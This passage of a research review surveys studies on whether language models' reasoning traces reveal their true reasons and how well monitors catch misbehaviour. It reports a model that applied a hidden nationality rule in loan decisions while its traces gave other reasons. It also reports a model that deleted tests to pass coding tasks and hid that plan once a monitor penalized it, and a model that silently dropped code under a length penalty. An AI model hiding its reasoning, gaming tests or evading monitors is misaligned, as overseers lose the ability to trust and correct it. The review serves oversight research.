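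Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 existing models by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time. They call a sentence necessary if deleting it changes the answer. On school mathematics, 87.5 percent of the sentences by OpenAI's o4-mini were necessary, compared with 8.8 percent for GPT-5.4 and 4.8 percent for a version of Claude Opus. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, the figures were 91.3 and 92.5 percent. They conclude that models use their written reasoning because of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

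The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The two DeepSeek models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made its R1 models of those sizes by SFT on the full R1's traces. If anything, their scores suggest that SFT can pass on a habit of relying on written steps. Nemotron-Ultra, which the paper lists among the models without such reinforcement learning, scored 88.7 percent. Without public information on how xAI trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, the paper classified it by its behavior, which makes that case circular. Basu and Chakraborty also cite work by Han and colleagues in which RLVR reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points.

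### A trace that steers the answer and hides the reason

Even when an answer depends strongly on the trace, the trace isn't guaranteed to reveal why the model chose that answer. In *Do models say what they learn?*, an informal study of loan decisions, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on invented applications, rewarding it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. The model followed the rule 99.5 percent of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. For a Canadian applicant whose expenses exceeded income by $1,090, the model wrote in its trace that the deficit was a minor concern. For an American with an otherwise identical application, it described a high risk of default.

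The researchers then took 1,200 traces that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application and kept the trace fixed. About 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its written argument. When the model could continue writing after the trace, 75 percent stayed the same. When the researchers deleted the second half of the trace and let the model continue, only about 37 percent stayed the same.

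A causal test shows that this trace has a large effect on the answer, but an overseer who read a single trace would still get the wrong explanation. Comparing the traces for two applicants who differ only in nationality would expose the rule, so an overseer may learn more from comparing similar cases than from reading one carefully.

In a discussion below the study, one commenter argued that the dependence was an accident of short training. The trace and the applicant's nationality always indicated the same answer, so, in the commenter's view, training did not push the model to ignore its trace. The commenter expected that with more training or more varied tasks, the model would base its answer only on nationality. Arditi replied that the aim was to see what models learn naturally in this setting. Nobody in the discussion tested the prediction with a longer run.

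### Text that no longer does anything

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can leave a reasoning trace full of text that has no function. GRPO gives every token of a successful answer the same credit, so it reinforces phrases that merely accompanied success along with those that caused it. Early in training, the model may need to write out a rule to apply it. Later it may learn to apply the rule directly, but a reward for correct answers does not discourage it from still writing the rule out.

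The loan study provides some support for this. GRPO tended to make the model mention an attribute more often if mentioning it had correlated with correct decisions before training, and less often if mentioning it had correlated with wrong ones, even though the model's final decisions depended almost entirely on whichever attribute the researchers had chosen to reward.

Arditi also tested this directly by making the trained loan model decide without writing a trace. Its agreement with the nationality rule fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent with the original instructions, and to 81.3 percent with instructions that asked only for a decision. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over chance. Arditi takes this as evidence that the trace is mostly unnecessary and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, but the trace may still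 have contributed to the decisions.

Readers of the essay raised two objections. The first is that a length penalty should remove text that doesn't help the model reach the answer, since the model would earn more by leaving it out. According to the essay, this is true, but a penalty might also encourage the model to compress its reasoning into a private code. The second is that hard problems, such as a 20-line proof, can't be solved without intermediate steps. The reply is that a model might learn to work out five lines at a time internally and still write all twenty. That seems plausible, and it means a model could need a written trace to solve a problem even if many of the sentences in it are unnecessary.

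A different kind of long, useless trace can appear when developers penalize what a model writes. The essay discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When rewarded only for results, the model stated this plan briefly and openly in its trace. When a monitor also penalized traces that mentioned cheating, the model wrote a long, apparently honest attempt at the problem but then deleted the tests.

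An overseer can sometimes catch such cases by cutting the trace short instead of reading it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) stop a model at different points in its trace and measure the reward its answer would earn at each. A model that has found a loophole earns a high reward after a small part of the trace. This method performed more than 65 percent better than a 72B model that read the traces in mathematics, and more than 30 percent better than a 32B one in coding. A low CIR on a task that should require reasoning is a similar warning sign.

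### When RLVR makes traces easier to monitor

Earlier studies had noticed that traces often become more revealing early in RLVR, although the reward doesn't depend on this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how general the effect is. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on mathematics, code, science, instructions with checkable requirements, and combinations of these. Both models had already learned to write long traces through SFT.

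In most of their tests, the researchers add a hint to the question and see whether it affects the model's answer. A second model reads the trace and tries to tell whether it did. The score is

share of influenced answers the monitor catches × share of other answers it clears

A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 70 percent scores 0.56, while one that flags everything scores 0. The table gives the gains averaged over the two models. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is the further change from that peak.

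| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following data gave the largest early gain, and the full mixture kept improving for the longest time. Science training made Qwen3-4B's traces harder to monitor on some tests. The early gain uses the best of several noisy measurements, so it would probably be positive even if training had no effect. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the gains themselves.

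Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After 600 steps on the other data, another 600 steps on instruction-following data raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.542 to 0.639 and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.566. These runs were longer than the others, which may account for some of the gain. Monitorability correlated positively with ability in some subjects and negatively in others, so better monitorability did not simply follow from greater ability.

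Xiong and colleagues link the gains to narrower output. Checkpoints with less varied responses usually had more monitorable traces, with a correlation of −0.82 on medical questions for the smaller model. A model that always reasons in much the same way may be easier to monitor, so the loss of alternative solution paths under reinforcement learning could partly help an overseer. However, variety and monitorability both change during training, so the correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Training on hard problems, which the model seldom solved, led to an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The researchers suggest that rare rewards gave GRPO little chance to narrow the output.

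The attention measurements are less reassuring. In more monitorable checkpoints, the trace and the answer both attended more to the question, but the answer tended to attend less to the trace. The trace might then mention a hint because the hint is in the prompt, even if the answer doesn't get the hint through the trace. To check this, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and tested whether the answer followed. For Qwen3-4B, models that scored well on the hint test usually scored well on this test too, while for the smaller model the agreement was good in mathematics but inconsistent elsewhere.

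There was no arm with further SFT, so the study cannot say whether RLVR improves monitorability more than SFT would.

### Do length penalties hide the reasoning?

A model that has to be brief might leave out what an overseer needs to see. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, list length penalties among the reasons to expect traces to become less informative over time. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reported evidence for this concern. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models mentioned hints in the question less often after training with a length penalty.

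A short, informal project in 2026 found the opposite. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and an 8B Nemotron model on mathematics with a similar penalty, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

1 − α / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here z is how many standard deviations longer the answer is than the average correct answer in its group. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.80, one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71, and one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89.

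They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's opinion, and looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. The more the training had shortened a model's traces, the more often the model gave the hint as a reason for the switch. Shorter traces explained only part of this increase. For the most heavily penalized version of Qwen3-4B, about 59 percent of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for the change in length.

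The two studies disagree largely because they define faithfulness differently. The earlier paper searched for keywords such as "professor", so a trace that mentioned the professor's view and then dismissed it counted as faithful. The later project used a language model to judge whether the trace presented the hint as a reason for the answer. It also applied this definition to the earlier paper's models, and faithfulness rose with the penalty there too. Moving the hint within the prompt also changed the rates considerably. The newer definition suits the question better, because a trace that claims to reject the hint and then adopts its answer is misleading. But it covers only answers that the hint changed, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

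Xiong and colleagues used token caps instead of a penalty, training the 1.5B model on the same mathematics problems with caps of 4,096, 6,144 and 8,192 tokens. Average monitorability was 0.36, 0.34 and 0.29, respectively, so the tightest cap gave the most revealing traces, but slightly lower performance. Their score does account for false alarms. All of these models started with long traces, though, so the results may not hold for models whose traces are already short.

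An overseer might want to learn more from a trace than whether the model used a hint. In the 2026 project, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to move one method out of a piece of code and return the complete program. After training with a strong length penalty, the model often left out later methods that needed no changes. A language model that read the traces could not tell when Qwen3-4B would leave them out.
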